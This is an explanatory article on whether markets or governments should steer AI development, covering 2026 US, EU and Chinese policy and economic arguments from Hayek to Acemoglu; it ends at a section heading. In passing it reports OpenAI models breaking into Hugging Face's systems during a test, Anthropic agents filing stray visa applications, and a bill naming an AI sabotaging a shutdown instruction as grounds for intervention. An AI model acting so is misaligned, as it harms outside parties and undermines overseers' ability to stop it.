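# Who should steer AI development, markets or governments, and whether governments could use AI to entrench their power

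## What steering AI means and who holds the levers now

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems that do things people otherwise do by thinking, such as writing software or reading medical scans. Its most expensive branch, frontier AI, consists of the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A handful of companies build these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Governments pay for some of the underlying research, buy the products and write the laws. Economists, politicians and the companies disagree about this division of labour. Some would leave the direction of AI to competing companies, some want governments to correct the companies' choices, and some want the state to own the technology. There is also a worry that officeholders who fear losing power might hold AI back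 or use it to stay in office.

Steering AI means influencing which systems people build, how fast they build them, for what uses and under whose control. These can often change separately. With the same budget, a laboratory can train a model that reads scans in place of a radiologist or one that points the radiologist to the scans worth a second look. Economists call this the direction of innovation, meaning the kinds of technology that research effort goes into, as distinct from how much research there is. Speed can change without a change in direction. If a country approves data centres (the warehouses of processors on which companies train and run AI) twice as quickly, it gets more of whatever the companies were already making. Governments can also restrict how customers use a system without changing the system itself. The same language model can draft a tenant's complaint or rank the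 complainants by political loyalty, and a legislature can forbid only the ranking. Ownership determines who makes all these choices and who collects the profits.

### The levers

Company boards and their investors control private investment. Governments control most of the rest.

- Private investment. By a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the first-quarter earnings of 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025.
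- Research grants, which can pay for work that has no ready buyer. The US National Science Foundation has financed university AI institutes since 2020, at about $20 million each over five years. The Trump administration's 2025 plan for AI gives priority to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in a database of AI policies.
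- Procurement, meaning government buying, here of AI systems. In July 2026 the US military was widening its use of AI through partnerships with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia and SpaceX, as Qazinform's *U.S. lawmakers propose AI 'kill switch' legislation* reported. The terms of such contracts lay behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year.
- Regulation. On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed a law that shortens the time for challenging building projects on environmental grounds and limits who can sue. Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, adds that new data centres must plan to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or build their own power supply.
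- Export controls. Since 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department has required a licence, anywhere in the world, for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply more than a set amount of remote computing power to companies with headquarters in China, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.
- Equity stakes, or shares of a company's stock in the hands of the state or a public fund, with or without votes. In August 2025 the US government took just under 10% of the chipmaker Intel, with no seat on the board. Senator Bernie Sanders has a plan for public ownership in the AI industry itself.
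- Direct orders to a single company. Concern over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models led the US government to restrict their public release for a time, Qazinform reported.
- Prohibition. The European Union has banned "social scoring" since February 2025. The term covers systems that rate people on their behaviour and then treat them worse for it in unrelated settings.

### Who held the levers in late 2026

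In the United States, four boards decided where $725 billion would go, while the federal instrument that covered most of the American frontier developers at once was a one-page promise. On 29 September, Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general, though most other people reserve it for systems far beyond human ability.) The signatories promised to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole arrangement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms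 as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It also doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company hires its own auditor.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, so two of the four big spenders remain outside the accord. Both companies had joined the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, unenforceable pledges that the Biden administration secured in 2023. On 3 December, officials met the six companies that signed the new accord, which agreed to hire external auditors by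 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The board committees will only "aim" to meet by the January date. The deadlines make broken promises easier to spot, but the accord still has no penalty for breaking them.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which is to hear from consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force is advisory, and its report to the president is due after 120 days, in early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force's charter covers standards for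 advanced models, civil liberties, the costs of excessive regulation, and whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

Clayton has not waited for the report to start giving instructions. During tests between May and August, Anthropic's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. "We immediately told Anthropic, you need to get in there" and help those affected, he said in October, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. The request was reasonable, but it also shows how much a senior official can do by telephone before there is any statute on the subject. The testing of new models is similarly informal.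 An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process through which developers share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) pressed the administration in September to publish its framework for overseeing such models, arguing that a government reviewing them needs public oversight of its own.

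Some presidential influence is informal. Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia on 12 November in a scandal that also raised questions about chips reaching China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board said on 17 November it did not intend to bring him back, but reinstated him within a week, after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. The administration had earlier let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue.

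Congress is now trying to take some of that discretion away. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China, for at least 18 months, of chips a generation ahead of the H200. None of the bills was law yet. According to *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, the best remaining objection is that shutting Nvidia out of China gives its Chinese rival Huawei a protected home market in which to grow. If that is right, a control meant to slow China's AI would in time speed up its chip industry.

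Two further bills would create powers that no American official has today. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on 23 July, covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at cloud-computing prices and whose operators earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Those companies would have to keep the ability to throttle or shut down their models and report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, on grounds that include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Any order would have to be proportionate, and the company would carry it out, since the bill gives officials no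 access to its servers. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

The bill has an odd gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it excludes incidents during structured testing, although the breach that gave it momentum began inside a test. In that breach, OpenAI's models broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face. The bill was still in committee in late November, and Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January.

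Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further. Their bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place. Individuals who break the ban could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face dissolution. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Press accounts describe a narrower ban, on systems that exceed human ability. A regulator could argue that systems already on sale come close to meeting the bill's definition.

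The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill faced "long odds" when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September. In November, Democrats won control of both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Neither majority is large enough to override a veto, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress.

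The European Union already has the kind of statutory powers that American legislators are still drafting. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained a model and, for the most powerful models, assessing and reducing risks on a European scale. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, though the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fines. These powers cover any provider that offers its model in the EU, including American companies, but they have little influence on where AI investment goes.

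China combines state plans with private firms. The State Council, the country's cabinet, set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030, and its 2025 "AI Plus" plan added targets for spreading AI through the economy. Private companies do most of the frontier work. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance pay for it largely out of their consumer businesses, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. The state keeps a hold on these companies through regulation and shareholdings. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could sway opinion, and state-linked investors own 1% stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, which can bring a board seat. How private these firms are is disputed. Lau and colleagues note that the US Commerce Department had approved 150,000 advanced chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba by May 2026, and that the Pentagon now lists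 both as Chinese military companies.

### Entrenchment, and two dangers that people confuse

Officeholders entrench themselves when they make it harder for voters, courts, protesters or rivals to remove them. Fear of removal can push a government towards AI or away from it, and people often treat these two responses as one danger in public debate.

A government that suppresses AI does so because the technology would strengthen others, such as opponents who use it to organise or new firms whose wealth does not depend on official favour. It withholds licences or lets rules pile up until nobody can comply. The public loses the benefits, and outsiders can mistake the policy for caution. A government that adopts AI for control wants more of it sooner. It buys systems that watch, sort or persuade its citizens, and may subsidise the firms that make them, so the policy looks like enthusiasm for innovation.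 A government could also do both by keeping the strongest models for its own agencies and denying them to everyone else.

The safeguards therefore differ. Limits on a state's power to block companies help against suppression, but they don't stop an interior ministry from buying face recognition. Strict rules on police use of AI address that problem but don't stop a state from blocking companies. A shutdown power like the one in the Kill Switch Act could stop a runaway system, but a president facing defeat could also try to use it against a service his opponents rely on. How narrow the grounds for an order were, and how quickly a court could review it, would then matter more than what the Act's sponsors intended.

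### Three positions and four questions

Defenders of markets hold that competing companies should set the direction of AI, with the state enforcing general law on fraud, contracts and injury. They argue that customers and investors know more than officials about what is worth building, and lose money when they are wrong. Others would leave the companies in private hands but have governments correct their choices through taxes, grants, procurement and rules. They argue that prices leave out externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people other than the buyer and the seller. Supporters of public ownership doubt that such correction is enough. They want the state to hold large stakes in the companies, nationalise them, or build frontier systems itself.

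Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions. The first is whether the market misdirects AI, so that companies build too much of one kind of system and too little of another. If it doesn't, the case for correction is much weaker, though safety rules might still be justified. The second is whether governments can steer competently. A flawed market may still do better than a ministry that backs the wrong technology for ten years, so someone can accept every complaint about the companies and still defend markets. The third is what rulers do when a technology threatens their position. If they mostly block it, the main harm from state power over AI is lost progress, but if they mostly adopt it, each new lever could also help them stay in office. The fourth is who can stop them. Courts, legislatures and voters might, and so might companies and their employees, who can refuse to build or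 sell. That last check is weakest under public ownership, because the people who might have refused an order would then be working for the government that gave it.

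## The case for leaving the direction to markets

People who want competing companies to set the direction of AI make three arguments, which concern what planners can know, experimentation, and political power. The first is the best-known argument for markets. Economists developed it long before there was an AI industry, in a dispute over whether a central board could plan a whole economy. A person could accept any of the three without the others. For example, someone who thinks officials could forecast AI's effects quite well might still not want them to control it.

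### Knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no single mind could know everybody's wants and every available resource. If one could, finding the best use of those resources would be a problem of pure logic. Instead, millions of people each hold a few of the relevant facts, and many of these concern a particular place and moment, such as a machine standing idle or a ship about to sail half empty. A ministry can't gather these facts as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in ways that may affect the decision. Hayek concluded that the people who know the local circumstances should make the decisions.

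Those people also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and they can learn enough from prices. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and tens of thousands of buyers use less without knowing which happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise, and the adjustment spreads without anyone ordering it.

Something similar is now happening with AI. Companies charge for the use of their models by the token, a fragment of text, and the average price of a token fell 21% in a month in the autumn of 2026, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Ramp can see what American businesses buy because it handles their card payments and expenses. Customer-support departments' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, without any official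 having to direct the money there. The rise may have come from those departments using cheap models as chatbots.

Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, though he thought this was a small part of what an economy needs to know. Such knowledge matters more for AI than it did for tin in his example. A panel of scientists may well judge better than customers whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, but it has no special insight into whether a particular hospital needs software to read scans or to schedule them.

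In 2023 the economist Noah Smith made a related argument about AI and jobs in Noahpinion's *Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers is a bad idea*. He was responding to people such as the economist Daron Acemoglu, who wants policy to favour AI that makes workers more productive over AI that replaces them. Smith objects that nobody can tell the two apart in advance. He asks the reader to imagine being given a list of coming technologies in 1870, including electricity, cars and mass production, and having to sort them into those that would raise wages and those that would destroy jobs. Cars would plainly hurt people who looked after horses, but nobody could have counted the future jobs in car factories. A mathematical model would not have helped, because it would have needed numbers that nobody could estimate from earlier technologies. In 1970 nearly everyone still had work,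 at much higher wages.

Smith's modern example is the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2022 there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists. The example is telling, but it is only one forecast, and Smith was writing before the ten years were up.

*AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, examines the most promising target for steering, the "so-so" technologies that worry Acemoglu and others. These displace workers without saving the firm enough money to expand, raise pay or cut prices, so nothing makes up for the lost jobs. The usual example is the supermarket self-checkout, where customers do the cashier's work. To identify a so-so AI system in advance, an official would have to forecast whether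 it will assist workers or replace them, how much it will raise the firm's productivity, how many jobs it will create among suppliers and customers, and which later inventions will build on it.

The group's best evidence is AT&T's adoption of mechanical telephone switching, which put many women operators out of work. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that years later these women were less likely to be working, and those who had found jobs tended to earn less. Younger women entering the labour market found other work without a lasting loss. The mechanical switches also led to the digital ones that telecommunications now run on. This is a stronger case than the radiologists because, on the group's account, even an official who had correctly predicted the job losses would have been wrong to stop the switches.

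Defenders of markets tend to overlook a limit to this argument. Companies, like governments, can't forecast a system's effect on employment; they only have to guess whether somebody will buy it. Prices reflect some of what happens to workers, because a glut of laid-off clerks makes clerks cheaper to hire, but they don't show how the clerks are getting on. Buyers also influence prices in proportion to what they spend. Ramp estimates that 1% of businesses, mostly venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services, account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from business. What those two companies learn through prices therefore comes largely from a small and unusual group of customers.

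Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, used Hayek's point about ignorance to challenge Hayek's conclusion. If nobody can foresee the consequences of an innovation, nobody can promise that they will be good. Admirers of free markets are therefore wrong to take the speed at which competitors find new opportunities and cut costs as proof that competition serves everyone. Witt concludes only that defenders of markets shouldn't oppose redistribution or environmental concerns absolutely.

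### Experiment

The natural reply to Witt is that a company can abandon a bad idea faster than a government can. In a 1968 lecture that Beck summarised in *Competition As A Discovery Procedure*, Hayek described competition as a way of finding facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. Competition is worth having only where nobody can predict the result, and AI is a good example. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, points out in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a few years ago the public had not heard of some of today's leading AI firms. A ministry choosing national champions then could not have chosen those firms.

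Competition also makes companies bear their own losses. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates that Google's share of business spending on access to AI models fell from 21% to 9% in a year. Google's shareholders bore that loss, and the customers went to other providers.

Thierer expects officials to handle failure differently, and cites the economist Alfred Kahn. Kahn wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to identify the public interest with the health of the existing companies. President Carter later appointed him to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline routes and fares. Kahn decided that the board was so captive to the airlines that abolishing it was the only effective remedy, and he helped abolish it. The Economic Innovation Group fears that AI companies could capture their regulators in the same way.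 The laboratories know far more than any regulator, and the cost of training a model already keeps small firms out of the market, so rules that the largest companies helped write could keep small firms out for longer.

Thierer also credits private enterprise with America's lead over other countries. The research group Epoch AI finds that American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months. This lead is weak evidence that markets do better than state direction, because most of China's leading developers are also private companies, and American export controls restrict the chips they can buy.

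The experiment argument is weak where it assumes that failures stay small. They do when each investment is small relative to the economy, but AI investments are now very large. *Anthropic's IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (Bloomberg Opinion, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic alone are due to spend $1.3 trillion on data centres, chips and computing power by the end of 2030, and that borrowing for AI infrastructure is already affecting the bond market. If investments on that scale fail, people who never chose to invest in AI will share the loss. Cheaper experiments are also continuing. In a September survey of 200 companies cited in the same article, cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for more than a third of businesses' token use, up from 23% a year earlier.

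### Political power

Thierer would object to state control of AI even if officials were well informed. In an essay for the R Street Institute, he considers the possibility that AI becomes the main way people find and produce information. If officials own part of the companies or negotiate "partnerships" with them, what a model may answer and which sources it favours become political decisions. Thierer calls places where officials can intervene "control points", and he expects them to multiply. When many separately owned companies offer models, an official who wants to suppress an opinion has to pressure every one of them, and users who dislike one company's filter can switch to another's.

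He offers two precedents. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, which suggests that a shareholding meant for national security can serve other political ends. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. Carr's leverage comes from licensing and a vague "public interest" standard rather than shares, so the example counts against loosely worded regulation at least as much as against public ownership.

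*The Third Artificial Intelligence*, in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, traces the idea that private wealth restrains rulers through the economist Albert Hirschman to writers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. One of them, James Steuart, thought that a complex economy would restrain a prince better than a constitution, because disrupting trade would impoverish his own kingdom. The article accepts that this worked for a time and that bond markets still restrain governments. It adds that the greatest merchants later became princes themselves, with the same passions and fewer restraints.

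Private ownership also gives less protection if a president can get his way by asking. Nvidia's directors answered to private shareholders but still gave way to Trump and Vance over Jensen Huang. Whether AI developers resist such pressure better has to be judged separately, from their own disputes with the government.

### What the state may still do

All of these writers accept some role for the state. Thierer accepts broad-based taxes and rules that apply to every industry, and in testimony to a House committee quoted a statement that discrimination and data-security laws cover AI systems "just as they would in any other context". On that view, a lender breaks the same law whether its model or its clerks turn people down because of their race, and a person injured by a faulty AI product can sue its maker as they could sue the maker of a faulty ladder.

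Competition law follows from Hayek's reasoning. He called monopoly a "halfway house" between central planning and competition, because it hands the planning to an organised industry, and he said few people like it when they see it.

The Economic Innovation Group would keep public funding for research, noting the government's role in the early internet, GPS and mRNA vaccines. It says this differs from steering because no grant reviewer asks how an invention will affect demand for labour. The distinction is weaker than the group suggests, since a government that funds interpretability research instead of robotics has chosen a direction. Still, unlike a ban, a grant leaves every company free to try something else.

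Smith would have the state do the most. He wants stronger unions, and notes that German unions, which have seats on company boards, tend to support automation. He wants near-universal cash benefits that a government could raise quickly if jobs started disappearing. He also suggests a tax on profits whose rate rises automatically when workers' share of national income falls too low. He partly credits governments for the good outcome of the earlier industrial revolution, because they responded to its inequality with new taxes, welfare states and labour laws. His programme is large by American standards, but it doesn't require anyone to predict what a particular technology will do.

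### A market of a few firms

Hayek's argument assumes many separate planners, and some critics deny that AI has them. Sarah Myers West is managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the technology industry's power. In early 2024 she wrote in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* that a handful of firms control the cloud infrastructure, data and labour that large AI systems require. She argues that the same firms have also set the course of research for over a decade, by influencing which work advances a researcher's career, brings prestige at conferences or counts as leading edge. The industry's preference for ever larger models suits the companies that own the data centres.

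The figures since then support her on ownership, though some of them also show how quickly positions shift.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing power that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own (Epoch AI) | 63% (early 2024) | 71% (end of 2025) |
| Anthropic's share of business spending on model access (Menlo Ventures) | 40% (2025) | 55% (2026) |
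| OpenAI's share of the same spending (Menlo Ventures) | 27% (2025) | 31% (2026) |
| Google's share of the same spending (Menlo Ventures) | 21% (2025) | 9% (2026) |
| Share of Ramp's business customers that pay SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok (Ramp) | 4.1% (September 2026) | 6.3% (October 2026) |

The computing figures come from Epoch AI, whose newsletter gives a slightly lower share, about two thirds. Epoch also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, the most successful newcomers, rent almost all their computing power from the big cloud companies. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic's lead looks narrower in data from Ramp, which found in October that 44.8% of its customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Even so, Menlo's market-share figures show a very concentrated business. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results.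 The three largest firms alone total more than 4,000, and under the 2023 merger guidelines from American antitrust agencies, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800.

A defender can answer that rivalry matters more than the number of firms. In his 1946 lecture *The Meaning of Competition*, Hayek used "competition" in its everyday sense of rivalry and rejected the textbook model of "perfect competition" as a guide to it. There is plenty of rivalry in AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median model has led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (summer 2026), which used Epoch's data. Open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, according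 to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Customers can take advantage of this rivalry. Businesses have more bargaining power than the laboratories in contract talks and are finding it ever easier to switch models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*.

This is a good reply on prices but a weaker one on direction. The count is by model, so it may include cases in which a company overtook itself. Even with a new leader every seven weeks, every leader could be the same kind of system, a large general-purpose model that needs a vast data centre, and Myers West's complaint was about the kind of system. SpaceXAI's rise shows that a newcomer can break in, but Ramp credits the company with an "immense compute advantage", which few newcomers have. Bloomberg Opinion adds that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon can profit whichever model a business chooses, because they sell the computing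 power that models run on.

Half a dozen strong rivals can be enough to push prices down, but Thierer's political argument depends on there being many more owners. A president can gather the heads of six companies in one room, as Trump did in September.

### Harm to outsiders

A customer who gets a good product cheaply has little reason to care about the damage it does to somebody else. Hugging Face was not buying anything when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test, and the people named in Anthropic's stray visa applications were not Anthropic's customers. Hayek's argument is weaker here than it is on jobs, because knowing that a model shouldn't break into other people's computers doesn't require a forecast of the labour market in 2050.

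Some conservatives reject the market case. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (2026) that companies that maximise profit won't reliably protect privacy, competition or civil liberties. He points to children who form romantic attachments to chatbots, and to Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of its technology. He also fears that a few companies with political leanings could sway public opinion, or give in to foreign governments that want them to censor. Thierer makes a similar argument about government officials.

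The standard reply is that courts can make companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to avoid it. This works best when victims can identify the company responsible and it can afford the damages. It works badly when the harm is spread thinly over millions of people, or when a disaster causes more damage than the company's assets can cover.

Thayer wants clear but fairly mild rules on transparency, accountability and fair access, and says he doesn't want heavy-handed regulation. He disagrees with the defenders of markets about timing. Smith would prefer to set up benefits and taxes now, before anyone knows whether they will be needed, but thinks it would be tolerable to let innovation take its course and start taxing AI or paying benefits if jobs disappear. Thayer points to social media, where he says late regulation left a few companies entrenched and the harm close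 to irreversible. Waiting is safe only if governments can still tax and regulate the winners later, and Myers West argues that the largest firms already have more economic power than many nations.

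## The case for governments correcting the market's direction

Safety rules and lawsuits deal with harm from products that companies have already chosen to build, but some economists think the trouble starts earlier, in the choice of what to research. Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist whose views on AI and jobs Noah Smith disputed, made this argument in a lecture to the American Economic Association in January 2023. He assumes that private companies and scientists are better placed than officials to experiment and invent. But they pick projects by profit, and he argues that profit can favour the worse technology in ways an outsider can measure.

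### Two projects

Suppose a firm can afford only one of two research projects. Project A would earn the firm 10 and harm other people by 4. Project B would earn it 8 and help other people by 3. The firm picks A, though society would gain 6 from A and 11 from B. Nobody has cheated or miscalculated. A rival with the same two options would also pick A, so more competition wouldn't help.

A subsidy to B or a tax on A changes the firm's choice if it is more than 2. The firm gives up 2 by moving to B, so society gains only if the gap between the two projects' externalities is more than 2. Here the gap is 7, because A's externality is minus 4 and B's is plus 3. If A harmed nobody and B helped others by only 1, society would gain 10 from A and 9 from B, so the subsidy would make things worse. If the taxes that fund the subsidy discouraged work and investment worth 1, the gap would have to be more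 than 3.

An official doesn't need to know what either project would earn. If she sets the subsidy equal to the gap, the firm, which knows its own profits, will choose B exactly when B is better for society. Her estimate can also be some way off. With these profits, the firm would still make the right choice if she put the gap at 4 or 12, and would make the wrong one only if she put it below 2. The dispute with defenders of markets is therefore about whether officials can estimate the gap, and the objection that nobody can forecast a technology's effect on jobs applies to that estimate.

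### How profit allocates scientists

Acemoglu's model has two technologies that do similar work and a fixed number of scientists to improve them. A scientist who invents a better machine owns the invention and sells the machine for more than it costs to make. Competitors who could copy it less efficiently limit this markup. Scientists work on whichever technology would earn them more from an invention. Those earnings depend on the number of buyers, the price of other inputs such as fuel, and the markup. Harm to outsiders affects none of these, so it doesn't influence the scientists' choice.

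As one technology improves, its products become plentiful and cheap, which makes further work on it less rewarding and sends some scientists to the other technology. But past advances also make the next advance in the same field easier, which Acemoglu calls path dependence. If path dependence is strong enough, all research ends up in one technology, even if its only advantage was a slight head start.

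He then asks what a planner would do who could move scientists but could not change prices. Call the technologies 1 and 2. The ideal ratio of technology 2 to technology 1, divided by the ratio that the market produces, is

[(m₁/m₂) × (1 + m₂)/(1 + m₁) × (1 − t₂)/(1 − t₁)] raised to the power s/(1 − d·s)

Here m is the markup, t is the harm to outsiders relative to what the technology adds to output, s is how easily one technology can replace the other, and d is the strength of path dependence. The formula holds when d·s is below 1. A result of 1 means the market's balance is right. A result below 1 means too much research goes into technology 2, because its markup is higher or because it does more harm. In all three industries that Acemoglu studied, the exponent in the formula is greater than 1, so a modest harm produces a larger error in the direction of research.

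### Robots, medicine and cars

Acemoglu bases his estimate of automation's harm on the finding that people who lose their jobs earn about 15% less afterwards. He takes this as a sign that their old employers paid them more than their time was worth elsewhere. A firm that replaces a worker on $20 an hour saves $20, but the worker's time is worth only $17 to society in its next best use, so the firm automates some work that a person could do at a lower cost to society. Combining this gap with an earlier estimate of the jobs that robots eliminate, he gets a harm (t) of 0.07.

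He estimated the other numbers from patents in 66 countries between 1986 and 2015, using the fact that countries with ageing workforces develop more automation. The exponent is about 2.8, and 0.93 raised to that exponent is 0.82, so the ideal ratio of automation to other technology is 18% lower than the actual one.

In the table, the market does too much of the technology named first in each pair.

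| Technologies | Source of the distortion | Ideal ratio as a share of the actual one | Estimated loss, as a share of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation and other technology | 15% wage premium | 0.82 | about 1% |
| Automation and other technology | 7.5% wage premium | 0.91 | 0.2% |
| Curing and preventing disease | Markups | 0.43 | 6% of health consumption |
| Curing and preventing disease | Health gained per dollar | 0.58 | 18% of health consumption |
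| Dirty and clean car technology | Climate damage in the US | 0.44 | 3% |

In medicine the distortion comes largely from prices. Acemoglu estimates that companies selling cures, such as drug makers, charge about 2.7 times their costs, while companies in prevention, such as vaccine makers, charge about 1.5 times theirs. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found that the patent system also favours treatments for late-stage cancer over early treatment and prevention, because patents last for a fixed number of years and prevention trials use up more of them.

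The result for cars depends on whose losses a government counts. Acemoglu used a climate cost of $185 per tonne of carbon dioxide, of which about 14% falls on the United States. If a planner counts the damage to the whole world, the ideal amount of research on dirty engines falls almost to zero. The same question arises with AI, because a model that breaks into computer systems can hurt people in countries whose governments had no say in its release.

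Automation is the closest of these cases to AI and has the smallest loss. The estimate from individual firms' patent data is 2% to 3%, which is still small enough that a badly run programme could waste as much as it saved. Acemoglu asks readers to treat all the figures with "ample caution", and the automation data end before large language models existed.

He also left out effects that he could not easily measure, including inequality and fashions among researchers. He suspects that fashion matters a great deal in AI. Many researchers regard matching human performance as the field's main goal, an ambition he traces to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, and this draws them towards building systems that replace people. If he is right, the true loss from AI is higher than his estimate for automation. But his method can't yet test this, his most specific complaint about AI, and he accepts that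 it is hard to tell from outside whether a research community's enthusiasm is a fad.

### Which AI helps workers

Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz have tried to identify what makes an innovation good for workers. In *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), they consider whether it complements or replaces labour, how much of the product's value goes to workers, and how well off the affected workers are to begin with. A 2021 version of the paper contrasts navigation systems, which let people who don't know a city take driving jobs, with autonomous vehicles, which may mostly replace drivers. Navigation systems also take away an advantage from drivers who have spent years learning the streets, which is one reason why the incomes of the workers who gain and lose matter.

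Korinek and Stiglitz's results suggest that subsidising whatever "makes workers more productive" may not be the best way to raise wages. If firms need workers and machines together in fairly steady proportions, which they think the more plausible case, a planner who wants higher wages should prefer innovations that make the machines more productive. Better machines make a firm want more people to work with them, but if each clerk can do the work of two, the firm may need fewer clerks. Progress also reduces the need for workers where customers won't buy much more of a product as it gets cheaper.

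These results support both sides of the argument. They show officials what to measure, such as how strongly customers respond to price, which economists can estimate for products already on sale. For products not yet on sale, officials would be guessing, and an AI assistant that looks friendly to workers could still lower their pay.

Korinek is more confident in *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, a plain account of the research published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking. He notes that American output per person has roughly doubled since 1980, while the median worker's real wage has grown by barely 10%. He takes this as a sign that technology is leaving workers behind, but it is weak evidence by itself because foreign competition and weaker unions could explain part of the gap.

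### When steering should give way to redistribution

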